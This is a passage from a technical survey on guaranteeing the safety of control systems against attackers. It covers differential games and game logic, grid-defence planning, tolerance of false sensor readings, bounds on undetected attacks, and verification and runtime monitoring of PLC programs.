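Even when Isaacs' condition holds, a controller that is stronger than its attacker can lose if it updates its command too slowly. Suppose only one attacker is active in the original game, but the controller has to hold each value of u for 2 seconds. The attacker sees u and can then shift x by up to 1.2 in either direction. The possible final positions span 2.4, which is wider than the safe band of 2, so the attacker can always push x out on one side. To keep x in the band, the controller must be able to choose a new command at least every 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 seconds.

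*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2005 theorem linking the sign of v to the winner leaves out the condition that, for each state and control input, the velocities the attacker can produce must form a convex set. In the paper's counterexample, the attacker can push only fully left or fully right and must hit a single point at a fixed time. According to the equation, the attacker wins, but the controller can wait until the attacker has drifted to one side and then push further that way. The attacker is only strong enough to cancel this push, so it cannot return to the point.

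That mistake is a cautious one, but they also correct one that is not. Some versions of the theorem count the controller as the winner in games where it must reach a target that includes its boundary, even though the attacker can stop it from getting there. Both problems arise only at states where v is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not be immediately concerned. The two-attacker example meets the missing condition because each attacker can choose any value in an interval.

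### Differential game logic

An engineer can try to prove in a formal logic that a winning strategy exists, instead of computing v over a grid of states. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) provides such a logic for games on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. The players are called Angel and Demon, and the controller is Demon in the examples below. The names do not indicate which player is good.

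A game is written like a short program from seven basic pieces:

| Notation | What happens |
|---|---|
| x := e | x immediately takes the value of e |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | x follows the differential equation for as long as Angel likes, provided that Q stays true |
| ?Q | Angel loses at once if Q is false |
| α ∪ β | Angel chooses whether to play α or β |
| α ; β | The players play α and then β |
| α* | The players repeat α, and Angel decides after each round whether to continue, but must stop eventually |
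| αᵈ | The players swap roles during α |

The formula ⟨α⟩P means that Angel has a strategy for making P true at the end of game α, whatever Demon does, and [α]P means the same with the roles swapped. Platzer proves that from every state, either Demon can make P true or Angel can make P false, but not both. So if the controller has no winning strategy in the model, the attacker has one.

A controller runs in a loop, and the attacker may be able to wait for any number of cycles. The rule for loops makes it unnecessary to examine them one by one:

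If P → [α]P is true in every state, then P → [α*]P is also true in every state.

If Demon can stay in P through any round that starts there, Demon can stay in P for as many rounds as Angel demands. Such a P is called an invariant.

Here is the earlier game with one attacker, in rounds of at most 1 second:

( {u := any value from −1 to 1}ᵈ ; d₁ := any value from −0.6 to 0.6 ; x′ = u + d₁ for up to 1 second )*

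The raised d after the braces swaps the roles, so Demon, the controller, chooses u. Angel, the attacker, sees u and then chooses d₁, the length of the round and the number of rounds. Take |x| ≤ 1 as the invariant and let the controller always choose u = −x. After s seconds of a round, x has become

x + s(−x + d₁) = (1 − s)x + s·d₁

Since s is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of x and d₁. Both lie between −1 and 1, so their average does too. The invariant therefore holds after the round wherever Angel stops it, and the loop rule extends this to any number of rounds.

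In this logic, the players' choices stay fixed while the differential equation runs. *Differential Hybrid Games* (Platzer, 2015) adds games in which both sides can change their inputs continuously. Its main proof rule requires that in every state the controller has a single input that keeps the motion from making the invariant less true, whatever input the attacker chooses.

In the two-attacker example, the invariant can be written as x² ≤ 1. The controller must keep the derivative of x², 2x·x′, at or below zero. When x is positive and the controller chooses u = −1, one attacker can raise this derivative to at most 2x(−1 + 0.6) = −0.8x, so the rule applies. Two attackers can raise it to 2x(−1 + 1.2) = 0.4x, and the proof fails. The check takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require solving the differential equation, and when it succeeds, the guarantee has no time limit.

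A controller can sometimes stay safe even when its opponent can overpower it. Platzer's main example is an airship that must avoid an obstacle. Its propeller is stronger than the local turbulence but weaker than the wind, so it can move sideways but cannot hold its position. Suppose the propeller's speed is 0.75 units per second, the turbulence 0.5 and the wind 1, and the obstacle's radius is 1 unit. The airship can move sideways at 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 or faster, so it needs at most 4 seconds to clear the obstacle, during which the wind carries it 4 units. If it starts directly upwind, it is safe as long as the obstacle's centre is at least 4 units away when it comes into view. The proof therefore depends on limits on how close an obstacle can first appear, as well as on the opponent's strength, because an opponent who could place an obstacle right in front of the airship would win.

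### From a proof to a controller

An ordinary mathematical proof can show that a winning strategy exists without providing one. Bohrer and Platzer's *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) uses a stricter logic in which a proof that something exists must include a way to compute it. A proof that the controller wins then corresponds to a program that plays the winning strategy. In the loop above, the program would read x in each cycle and send the command −x.

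Their example is a car that must stop exactly at a goal without passing it. The controller chooses the acceleration, and the opponent decides when the controller gets its next turn, between T/2 and T seconds later. The lower limit prevents the opponent from making the turns ever shorter so that time effectively stops. For each position, the proof constructs a range of speeds that are fast enough to reach the goal but slow enough to brake in time.

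*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) shows how to turn a game the controller can win into an ordinary hybrid system. In one example, a cart has a player at each end. The opponent pushes or pulls with L = −1 or L = 1, the controller answers with R = −1 or R = 1, and the cart moves at speed L + R. The controller's goal is to keep the cart still, which it can do by always choosing R = −L. Replacing the controller's free choice with the instruction R := −L leaves a system in which only the opponent makes choices. Engineers can then use tools for hybrid systems, which are much more mature than tools for games.

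This strategy requires the controller to see L before choosing its own input. If the controller had to choose first, the opponent could match its value and move the cart at speed 2. The inputs add up here as well, but the order of moves still matters because each side holds its choice for a whole round.

Until 2021, people had to write proofs in the constructive logic by hand. Bohrer and Platzer (2021) introduced Kaisar, a language and tool that checks these proofs, in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used it for models of cars and ground robots in which an adversary has limited power to disturb the controller's timing and the vehicle's motion. They also note that engineers rarely generate code from games, and that existing methods handle only small classes of games. A game can therefore in principle be turned into a working controller, but there is little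 practical experience with this.

### Three players and coalitions

Two-player games assign every device the controller does not command to the opponent. This is a sensible precaution if an intruder may have taken over all of these devices, but some may belong to operators who also want the plant to be safe. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, July 2026) presents a logic in which each of three players has a separate goal and any of them may form a coalition. A coalition wins if it achieves the goals of all its members, whatever the other players do. The logic can express that at least one coalition from a given list can win, or that every coalition on the list can.

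Butte illustrates this with a filling station that has only 5 litres of petrol left. A car driver and a motorcyclist each need all of it, and the attendant does not care who gets it. The driver cannot be sure of winning alone, because the attendant might serve the motorcyclist. The driver and the attendant can win together, but a coalition of all three cannot, because there is not enough petrol for both vehicles.

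In the two-attacker example, suppose that d₂ now belongs to a neighbouring operator who also wants |x| to stay below 1. In a zero-sum analysis, where one side's gain is the other's loss, d₂ still counts as an enemy and the plant can fail in 5 seconds. If the controller and the neighbour form a coalition, the neighbour only has to leave d₂ at zero, because the controller can handle d₁ by itself. Butte argues more generally that when players share a safety goal, zero-sum results are too cautious because they leave out what the players could achieve by coordinating.

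This saving makes the defender dependent on the neighbour's device. The coalition's guarantee no longer holds if an intruder takes over that device, so the engineer needs a reason to believe it will keep cooperating. Engineers can use the logic to establish what a coalition could achieve, but not to predict who will join it.

The third player does not make the logic more powerful, because every statement in the new logic has an equivalent in the old one. For any fixed coalition, Butte gives all the members' choices to Angel and everyone else's to Demon, which leaves a two-player game. With three players, four coalitions include the controller, so asking whether any of them can win amounts to asking four two-player questions joined by "or". Butte uses the equivalence between the logics to carry over the old one's main results about what can be proved. The new logic is more convenient, though,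 since one proof can often cover several coalitions.

So far the evidence is purely mathematical. The paper's examples are the filling station and a small abstract game, not grid controllers. Butte leaves building the logic into a proof tool and testing it on realistic cases to future work.

### Planning a grid's defences

Grid planners use a different kind of game, with only a few moves and no continuous motion. The defender first decides which components to protect. The attacker sees this and disables some of the others. The grid operator then reroutes power to keep as many customers supplied as possible. If h is the protection plan, a the attack and r the operator's response, the planner solves

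min over h of max over a of min over r of unmet demand(h, a, r)

where h must fit the defender's budget and a must fit the attacker's resources. Researchers call this a defender-attacker-defender model.

Salmerón, Wood and Baldick modeled the last two moves in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (2004). They looked for the most damaging attack possible with limited resources, assuming the operator responds as well as possible. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006), Brown, Carlyle, Salmerón and Wood added an earlier move in which the defender chooses what to protect. Later models allow the operator to switch lines in response, or include attacks that combine physical damage with computer tampering.

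The planner has to consider all the moves together. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 50 MW, supply a town that needs 100 MW. Losing any one line does no harm, so the town meets the N-1 criterion, but an attacker who can disable two lines leaves it 50 MW short. Protecting one line does not help, because the attacker disables the other two. Protecting two lines prevents any shortfall. A planner who judged each protective measure separately would therefore find no benefit in any of them.

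Checking every combination of components is impractical in a large grid, since a network with 1,000 components has about 166 million sets of three. *Optimal Power Grid Protection through a Defender-Attacker-Defender Model* (Yuan, Zhao and Zeng, 2014) avoids most of this work. Its algorithm finds the best protection plan against a short list of attacks, then finds the worst attack on that plan and adds it to the list. The true optimum is at least the damage calculated for the short list, which leaves out some attacks, and at most the damage from the worst attack on the current plan. The algorithm repeats these steps until the two figures are equal, which shows that the plan is optimal for the model.

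These models usually compare the grid's steady states before and after an attack, so they do not show whether frequency or voltage would leave its safe range in the seconds between. A differential game can address that question. A grid with enough intact lines to supply every customer could still black out if frequency or voltage swung too far during the transition.

### Computation, cost and missing moves

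Computation is the most immediate obstacle for differential games. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables, 10 billion for five and 10⁸⁰ for forty, the number of variables in a model of ten generators with four each. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. The study of an attack on automatic generation control discussed earlier had four. Mitchell and colleagues also describe projecting a large system onto several smaller ones, which makes the unsafe region larger than necessary but keeps the result valid. Hirsch and colleagues mention newer machine-learning methods. These can handle larger systems, but a learned approximation of v must be checked separately before it can count as a proof.

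Logical proofs avoid the grid of points but require human insight to find the right invariant. No general procedure can replace this insight, because the problem is undecidable. Platzer shows that working backwards from the goal to find the winning region can take infinitely many steps.

Another objection is that defending against the worst case may cost too much. In the two-attacker example, the controller would need a limit of 1.2 instead of 1 to hold out against both. With ten such devices under attack, it would need a limit of 6, even if ten simultaneous intrusions were very unlikely. Because the game assigns no probability to the attack, it cannot be used alone to decide how much protection is worth buying. But a planner can use it to work out what each increase in the budget would achieve, and weigh that against other uses of the money. In some plants, a guarantee that lasts until an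 operator or a relay can step in may be enough, and much cheaper than a permanent one.

The most serious limitation for security is that a game includes only the moves its modeler has written down. Bohrer and Platzer say their approach can represent adversaries who manipulate timing, sensing, control or physics, but the modeler has to add each of these powers to the model.

Differential game logic also assumes that both players see the true state. Platzer's 2014 paper sets aside games of imperfect information, in which a player must choose without knowing everything that has happened. The winning strategy u = −x works only if the controller knows x. If an attacker can falsify the reading of x, a controller that follows this strategy correctly may still push by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

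## What can be guaranteed when sensor readings are false

A safety proof usually treats a measured value and the true value as the same number. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, keep the two apart in a model of an automated car that must stop before it hits an obstacle. The controller may accelerate only if the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v satisfy

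2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

where A is the car's acceleration, B its braking rate and ε the longest time between decisions. This leaves enough room to accelerate until the next decision and still brake in time. Let A and B be 1 m/s² and ε be 1 second, and suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 60 metres from the obstacle. Accelerating would require more than 71 metres, so the controller brakes and the car stops after 50. If the speed sensor falsely reads 5 m/s, the controller calculates that 23.5 metres is enough and may accelerate. A second later the car is moving at 11 m/s, has 49.5 metres left and needs 60.5 to stop.

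The controller followed its rule, but the proof covers only cars whose sensor readings are correct. Designers can restore a guarantee only by assuming a limit on how many sensors an attack affects or on how far it can shift a reading without setting off an alarm.

### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

Suppose five noise-free sensors measure the level of one tank. If two give false readings, the other three all give the true level, so the majority reading is correct. If three give false readings, they may all give the same wrong level and form the majority. The engineer can still tell that something is wrong, because the readings differ, but cannot tell which group is correct.

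| Sensors that may be false | What the five readings guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Detection of any false reading, and the correct level |
| 3 | Detection, and at most two possible levels |
| 4 | Detection, and at most five possible levels |
| 5 | Nothing |

A system is observable if someone who knows its model can work out its state from its readings over time. It is r-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any r of its sensors. In general, when up to s sensors may give false readings, guaranteed detection requires s-sparse observability, and guaranteed recovery of the true state requires 2s-sparse observability. For the tank, at least one sensor must remain after removing s or 2s of them, so the limits are four false sensors for detection and two for recovery.

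Fawzi and colleagues give an equivalent test for recovery. Let A be the matrix that moves the state forward one step, and C the matrix that turns a state into sensor readings. Let z be the difference between two possible starting states. The readings then differ by Cz at first, by CAz a step later, and so on. Recovery from s false sensors is possible after T steps if and only if, for every nonzero z,

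number of sensors with a nonzero entry in Cz, CAz, …, or CAᵀ⁻¹z > 2s

This works because at most s of those sensors are false, so more than s true sensors contradict any wrong state. Accepting a wrong state would mean treating more than s sensors as false. In the tank, any difference in level shows up on all five sensors. Five is more than twice two but less than twice three, so the engineer can correct two false readings but not three.

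Adding sensors does not always make it possible to correct even one false reading. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle on a flat surface with eight sensors, two for each of its positions and speeds along two axes. If the two position sensors for one axis disagree, the speed sensors show how far the vehicle has moved but not where it started, so there is no way to tell which position is right. A false speed reading is easier to correct, because changes in position also reveal the speed.

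*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) examines plants with enough sensors to detect false readings but not enough to guarantee recovery of the true state. Its method calculates a candidate state from each of many groups of sensors and checks for a value that recurs. This can identify the true state, but the paper also gives conditions under which a wrong value recurs.

The limit on recovering the state also applies to stabilising the plant, whatever controller is used. Fawzi and colleagues show that if some controller can stabilise a linear plant despite attacks on its sensors, then the readings contain enough information to estimate the state. Engineers can therefore design an estimator that tolerates false readings and attach an ordinary controller to it.

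These results assume an exact linear model and an attacker who falsifies the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider a fixed set of false sensors realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. The limit on the number of false sensors, s, is harder to justify. One intrusion may compromise five identical sensors that report over the same network, which makes s equal to 5. A small s is more reasonable when the sensors use different physical principles and separate wiring.

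### Bounding the harm from an attack that raises no alarm

Some false data fit the plant's model and so pass consistency checks, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed for power grids and Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013) for linear systems more generally. Defenders therefore also calculate how much harm an undetected attack could do.

*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies a common kind of detector. An estimator predicts each sensor reading from a model of the system, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction, is too large.

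A tank with a single level sensor shows how this limits the harm. Let x be the true deviation from the target level, x̂ the estimate and r the residual. Without outside flows, the deviation shrinks by a tenth each minute, as in the earlier tank. The estimator follows the same rule but adds a fifth of the residual:

x⁺ = 0.9x and x̂⁺ = 0.9x̂ + 0.2r

The error e = x − x̂ then follows e⁺ = 0.9e − 0.2r. If the error starts at zero and every residual stays within a threshold τ, the error never exceeds 0.2τ/0.1 = 2τ. This is the same reachability calculation as before, with the residual in place of the disturbance. An operator can therefore keep the estimated level an extra 2τ away from the danger mark.

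A low threshold gives a tight bound, but sensor noise then sets off more false alarms. Suppose that without an attack the residual follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that the sensor reports once a minute:

| Share of normal readings that raise an alarm | Threshold | False alarms | Largest error without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 cm | 72 a day | 3.9 cm |
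| 1% | 2.58 cm | 14 a day | 5.2 cm |
| 0.1% | 3.29 cm | 10 a week | 6.6 cm |
| 0.01% | 3.89 cm | 1 a week | 7.8 cm |

Reducing false alarms from 72 a day to one a week only doubles the possible error. This tradeoff seems worthwhile, since operators are likely to ignore alarms that frequent. However, the calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed. If real noise produces more extreme readings, the threshold has to rise further to achieve the same reduction.

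An attack that never raised an alarm could be noticed because the usual false alarms would stop. Murguia and Ruths therefore consider attacks that leave the alarm rate unchanged. They assume that the attacker knows the whole system and can alter every sensor. Since these attacks still raise some alarms, some residuals may exceed the threshold by any amount, and the error has no absolute bound. Murguia and Ruths instead calculate an ellipsoid that contains the error as long as the noise and the residuals stay within ranges that each have a chosen probability.

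They also redesign the estimator to make this ellipsoid smaller. In the tank, adding a tenth of the residual instead of a fifth halves the bound, but the estimator then takes longer to correct errors that no attack caused. If the plant is unstable without control, no redesign gives a finite bound. With 1.1 in place of 0.9, for example, even a small error can keep growing while the residuals look normal. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) addresses the related problem of bounding the largest error at any moment.

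Margins that engineers added for other reasons can also limit the harm. In *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*, Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated grid control room on an artificial Texas network with 2,000 buses. Its software estimated the state of the grid, checked what would happen if any one line failed, and adjusted the generators accordingly. False data that passed the consistency check did not overload any line in normal operation, because the software had already left room for the loss of a line. But an attacker with detailed knowledge of the software could remove that protection. In one test, the grid looked secure to the operators, but the loss of a further line could have caused overloads. There were five such violations, the worst at 112.2% of a line's limit.

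Chu and colleagues also built a detector that compares the estimated loads with past ones. It checks small groups of neighbouring loads, because a change to a few loads would hardly show in a comparison of the whole grid. In tests, it caught almost every attack that would have caused a significant overload, but this result doesn't bound the harm from an attacker who has studied the detector.

### Keeping every possible state safe

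A controller can sometimes keep a plant safe even when it cannot determine the plant's true state. Suppose three of a tank's five level sensors read 1.1 metres, two read 1.0, and up to three may be false. Either level could be the true one, but the controller may be able to choose a flow that is safe for both.

In a 2024 paper, Tan and colleagues developed this idea for what they call severe attacks, in which so many sensors may be false that recovery cannot be guaranteed. They assume a known linear plant, noise-free readings and an attacker who knows the plant, its state and its defences. The attacker can replace the readings of up to s sensors with any values, but cannot switch to different sensors later.

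The controller first collects a few readings and works out every state that could explain them with no more than s false sensors. From then on, it looks for the command closest to its ordinary one that satisfies, for every possible state x,

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

This condition is a step-by-step version of the one in the grid filter described earlier. The barrier function h is again positive in the safe region, x⁺ is the state one step later, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe if every possible state was safe during the first few steps and the controller can always find a command that satisfies the condition.

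In a simulation of this, the eight-sensor vehicle had to keep its positions and speeds between −4 and 4. Three sensors gave false readings, and four starting states could explain the sensor data. The controller never identified the true one, but it kept the vehicle's path within the limits for all four.

Designers can also work out in advance which limits hold under any allowed attack. If one of the vehicle's sensors may give false readings, they can guarantee a speed limit, because the other sensors are always enough to determine the speed. The same theorem gives no advance guarantee for a limit on position, since the readings may be consistent with positions that are far apart.

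The controller may be unable to find a safe command. If, given the readings, the vehicle could be speeding towards either of two opposite walls, braking for one could mean accelerating towards the other. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, say that it is generally difficult to check beforehand whether a safe command will always exist, and that under some attacks the plant is at risk whatever the controller does.

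The 2025 paper also allows for noise in the true sensors. If each true tank sensor is accurate to within 1 cm and at most two of the five are false, any possible level must lie within 1 cm of at least three readings. At least one of those readings is true, so the possible level is at most 2 cm from the real one. The filter can no longer recover the exact level, so it adds a safety margin to cover the error.

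In flight tests, a real drone had to stay inside a boundary. Under a sensor attack, it behaved safely only with the filter. When the filter could not find a command that met every condition, it commanded the drone to stop. The theorem covers a simplified model in which the autopilot follows speed commands with a fixed lag, so the flight tests are useful evidence that the method can work on a real drone. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to nonlinear plants, which would reduce the need for such simplifications.

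Large plants are still a problem because the 2024 method tries every group of sensors whose readings might be true. There are 56 groups when three of eight sensors are false, and about 17 trillion when ten of 100 are false. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) seeks a safe command with less computation, but Tan and colleagues cite a proof that recovering the state is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no method that is fast for every large plant.

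### How much safety a false reading costs

Some plants are too complicated to prove safe even with true readings. Xiang, Fulton and Chong therefore ask whether false readings could make a safe plant unsafe. They call a plant robustly safe if being safe with true readings implies that it is also safe with false ones.

The proof compares the plant under attack with the same plant in normal operation. Suppose every run under attack has a matching normal run in which the important variables, such as position and speed, have the same values at the start and end of each control cycle. Then any harm the attack could cause could also happen without it, so if the plant is safe in normal operation, it is also safe under attack.

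The car fails this test with one speed sensor but passes with three and a majority vote, as long as at most one sensor gives false readings. Majority voting also works in the case study of anti-lock brakes, where a false wheel speed could make the controller release or apply the brake at the wrong time. The vote in these models checks whether readings are exactly equal, so a real system would need to allow for small differences between working sensors.

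Another case study concerns MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported that it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. In many of these aircraft, MCAS relied on only one of the two available sensors, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Xiang and colleagues leave the aircraft's motion unspecified and model only how the software uses the sensors. They prove robust safety for a simplified version of Boeing's proposed fix, which ignores both sensors if they disagree. The fix has to ignore both because, by the counting rule, two sensors can reveal that one is false but not which one. The proof does not show that the aircraft is safe with MCAS inactive.

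They also use the method to check that a minor sensor cannot interfere with a critical function. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they show that a false cabin temperature reading cannot change a car's position or speed in their model. Another case study applies the method to a car whose temperature and speed messages share an internal network.

Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, measure how close an attack brings the plant to danger, which a yes-or-no answer does not show. They find the shortest distance between the states the plant can reach and the unsafe ones, then divide the distance under attack by the distance without an attack. A ratio of 1 means that the attack does not reduce the distance, and a negative ratio means that it can make the plant unsafe.

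The simplest example is a cooling system that must stay at or below 105 degrees. Its controller checks the temperature once a minute and turns the cooling on if the reading is above 100. The temperature falls by half a degree a minute when the cooling is on and rises by one degree a minute when it is off. If the temperature starts at 100 degrees, it never exceeds 101, which leaves a margin of 4. If an attacker can shift the reading by 0.3 degrees, the cooling may stay off until 100.3, and the temperature can reach 101.3. The margin falls to 3.7, so the ratio of the margin under attack to the original margin is 0.925.

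The car from the start of this section has no safety margin, because its controller allows it to stop arbitrarily close to the obstacle. Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues redesigned the controller to act as if the car were going 2 m/s faster than the sensor reports. If the car also starts with enough extra room, it always stays more than 2 metres from the obstacle. If an attack can make the speed reading wrong by up to 1 m/s, the guaranteed gap shrinks to half a metre. That error is only half of the speed allowance, but it removes three-quarters of the gap because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

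Their last case study is a tank of salt water that starts with 50 pounds of salt and must keep at least 20. They prove that a sensor error of up to 3 pounds reduces the safety margin by at most 3 pounds. In this model, the actual reduction is zero, because the incoming water is salty enough to keep the tank above 25 pounds when the flow is on, and the amount of salt does not change when the flow is off. The proven bound is correct but conservative, so an engineer who relied on it alone might add protection the tank does not need.

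All these margins depend on a limit on the sensor error. A detector can impose one, but it will be larger than the detector's alarm threshold, τ. In the tank with one sensor, an attack that keeps every residual within τ can shift the estimate by up to 2τ, so the reading itself can be wrong by up to 3τ. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, τ is about 2.6 cm, and the engineer should assume a sensor error of up to 7.7 cm.

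## Proofs about controller programs, and where verified systems have failed

The proofs so far treat the controller as a formula, such as u = −x. In a plant, a PLC runs that formula as a program, which may contain mistakes or differ from the version the engineers analysed. Researchers can prove properties of the program itself, but these proofs assume that the tool that translates the program, the equipment that runs it and the wording of the property are all correct. When verified systems have failed, the cause has usually been a wrong assumption of this kind.

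### Checking a pump interlock

A PLC works in scans. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom and sets its outputs. Engineers often write safety programs as ladder diagrams, which imitate the wiring of electrical relays. Each rung typically computes one output.

Suppose a pump must never run while its outlet valve is shut, because the pressure could burst the pipe. An engineer writes two rungs, shown here as text:

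pump := run AND valve

valve := open

The operator supplies the inputs "run" and "open". The outputs "pump" and "valve" are 1 for running and open, and 0 for stopped and shut. The property to prove is that at the end of every scan

pump = 1 → valve = 1

This program violates the property. Suppose the valve is open, and the operator commands the pump to run and the valve to shut in the same scan. The first rung still uses the old value of "valve" and starts the pump, and the second rung then shuts the valve. Swapping the rungs removes the fault.

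A model checker can find such faults automatically. It turns the program into a mathematical model, lets every input take any value in every scan, and searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. The tool can prove the corrected program safe for an unlimited number of scans by k-induction, which checks that the first k scans are safe and that k safe scans in a row always lead to another safe one. Here k = 1 is enough, because the corrected program sets "pump" to 1 only when "valve" is already 1.

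The proof covers an intruder who takes over the operator's screen and sends these commands in any order, just as a reachability proof covers every input in W. But "valve" is only a number in the PLC's memory. The real valve may stick, or take ten seconds to open while the pump starts at once. An intruder may also change the command on its way to the pump, or load a program without the interlock. In each case the pipe can burst even though the theorem about the original program is still true.

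Engineers can include the physics by using a theorem prover. HyPLC, a tool that Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer presented in 2019, translates a PLC program into a logic that can also express the plant's differential equations. In each cycle of the model, the controller reads the sensors and sets commands, and then the plant evolves for at most a fixed time. As with the games in Platzer's logic, someone then has to find an invariant that every cycle preserves.

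### Errors in translations and requirements

General-purpose model checkers do not read ladder diagrams, so another program has to translate them. *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) tests the translator in a tool called ESBMC-PLC. It gives an independent, executable definition of the ladder language, with timers and counters checked against the code that OpenPLC, an open-source controller, runs. It then compares the verdicts from this definition with those from ESBMC-PLC on 13 benchmark programs. The verdicts agreed on ten, and the translator had mishandled timers in the other three.

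Two of the three errors were false alarms about a traffic light. The third involved a stairwell light that a motion sensor switches on and a timer keeps on. The property required the light to be on only while the sensor detects motion or a manual switch is on. The translator left out the timer, so the tool reported the program as safe, although the light stays on after the motion stops. The property was badly chosen, since a stairwell light is supposed to stay on for a while, but a tool that ignores a timer could also approve a program with a dangerous fault.

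The same team's *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) describes a version that models this timer and is designed to reject programs it cannot translate faithfully. That version correctly reports that the property is false. It also warns about a real fault in which pressing a button sets the manual switch and clears it within the same scan, so the buttons never turn on the light.

For this version, Dantas and colleagues prove that one pass through the translated program matches one scan of the original, under eight stated hypotheses. On 241 benchmark programs with known answers, the tool gave no wrong verdicts and proved 127 programs safe. It cannot yet prove properties that depend on more history than a single scan preserves. It also accepted only 115 of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub repositories, so it may not yet work on most real programs.

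*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from CERN used a tool called PLCverif to check a complete safety program at the German research centre GSI. The program keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. It used functions whose code the manufacturer keeps secret, so the team simulated these functions, wrote their own versions and verified that the copies behaved the same way in the simulated cases. One function took about 100 lines of code and six tables of 25 cycles each. The final proof depends on the copies also matching the original functions in cases the team did not simulate.

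Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. The program did what the engineers wanted, but they had not specified that behavior correctly. Finding these gaps is useful, but they also show how easily a team could prove the wrong property. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues add that the verifier itself may contain bugs.

### Attacks on control logic and the defences against them

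*SoK* (Sun, Mera and colleagues, 2020) reviews about thirty years of research on attacks that change a PLC's behaviour and on formal methods that defend against them. The researchers chose studies for their subject, citations or new direction, so the review reflects influential research rather than how often attacks happen. They sorted the studies by what an attacker could reach: the source code, the compiled program, or the running controller and its inputs.

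The survey found attacks at all three levels, including some that hide their changes from the engineers' own workstations. Of the 18 entries in its table of attacks, 12 concern running controllers, but 36 of the 55 defence studies it lists work from source code. A proof about source code cannot rule out changes made after the program is compiled and loaded.

The survey also names several obstacles to better proofs. Most studies do not model the plant, so they can show that a program follows its rules but not that the rules prevent damage. Engineers have to write most plant-specific requirements by hand, and may leave some out. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 100 on/off variables already have about 10³⁰ combinations. Tools therefore remove parts of the program that cannot affect the property under test. Sun and colleagues warn that malicious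 code could be in the removed parts. For example, code that copies plant data to an intruder would not affect the pump interlock, so a correct proof of the interlock would not reveal it.

Researchers also lacked shared test programs and actively maintained open-source tools, though this has improved. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification* (2026) publishes ladder programs with their properties and a tool for rechecking the results, and PLCverif now includes the functions that the CERN team modelled. However, better tools for checking source code do not guarantee safety at run time. *K-ESBMC*, for instance, explicitly assumes no faults or attackers.

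### Checking the plant while it runs

A runtime monitor checks whether the plant still behaves as its proved model allows. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives such checks from the model. In the earlier tank, where x⁺ = 0.9x + w and |w| ≤ 1, the monitor compares each reading with the previous one and raises an alarm unless

|x⁺ − 0.9x| ≤ 1

While this condition holds, an allowed disturbance could have caused the change in level, so the proof that the level stays within 10 cm of the target still applies. If someone opens a second inlet and the level rises from 5 to 6 cm, the left side of the condition is 1.5 and the monitor raises an alarm well before the level reaches the 12 cm limit.

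The warning is useful only if the plant cannot reach danger in a single step. From 10 cm, a total push of 2 cm takes the level to 11 cm, which is still safe, but a push of more than 3 cm takes it past 12 cm before the first alarm. The monitor also relies on the readings, so it cannot detect false readings that fit the model.

*HyTwin* (Paul, Mitsch and Garcia, 2025) combines monitors with automatic responses. It uses a digital twin, a software copy of the plant that is kept up to date with live data. When the twin's monitor detects a known attack, it triggers a response that the engineers have already proved effective. In the paper's model, the attacker can falsify readings, change the control program or alter commands, but cannot physically change the water level. The attacker may replace a command with a fixed value, shift it by a bounded amount, or do either only when the plant is in a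 particular state. A single proof can cover every attack of a given kind.

They also calculate a mitigation horizon, the longest an attack can last before the response comes too late. If an attacker holds a tank's inlet open and nothing flows out, it is

τ = (H − x)/f

where H is the highest safe level, x the current level and f the rate at which the water rises. A tank at 80 cm with a limit of 120 cm, rising 2 cm a minute, leaves 20 minutes to shut the inlet. If an attacker has also made the reading 10 cm too low, only 15 minutes remain.

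Their main theorem states that the protected plant stays safe if it is safe without an attack, the monitor misses no attacks, and the response works from every state in the invariant. However, their formula for the monitor is too weak. It requires only that whenever the monitor fires, the attack could have caused the observed change. A monitor that never fires meets this condition but gives no protection. The theorem also needs the monitor to fire whenever the attack changes a command. In their example, an attacker shuts a valve while the pump is running. The monitor for that attack does fire whenever a command is changed, so the error affects the general theorem but not the example.

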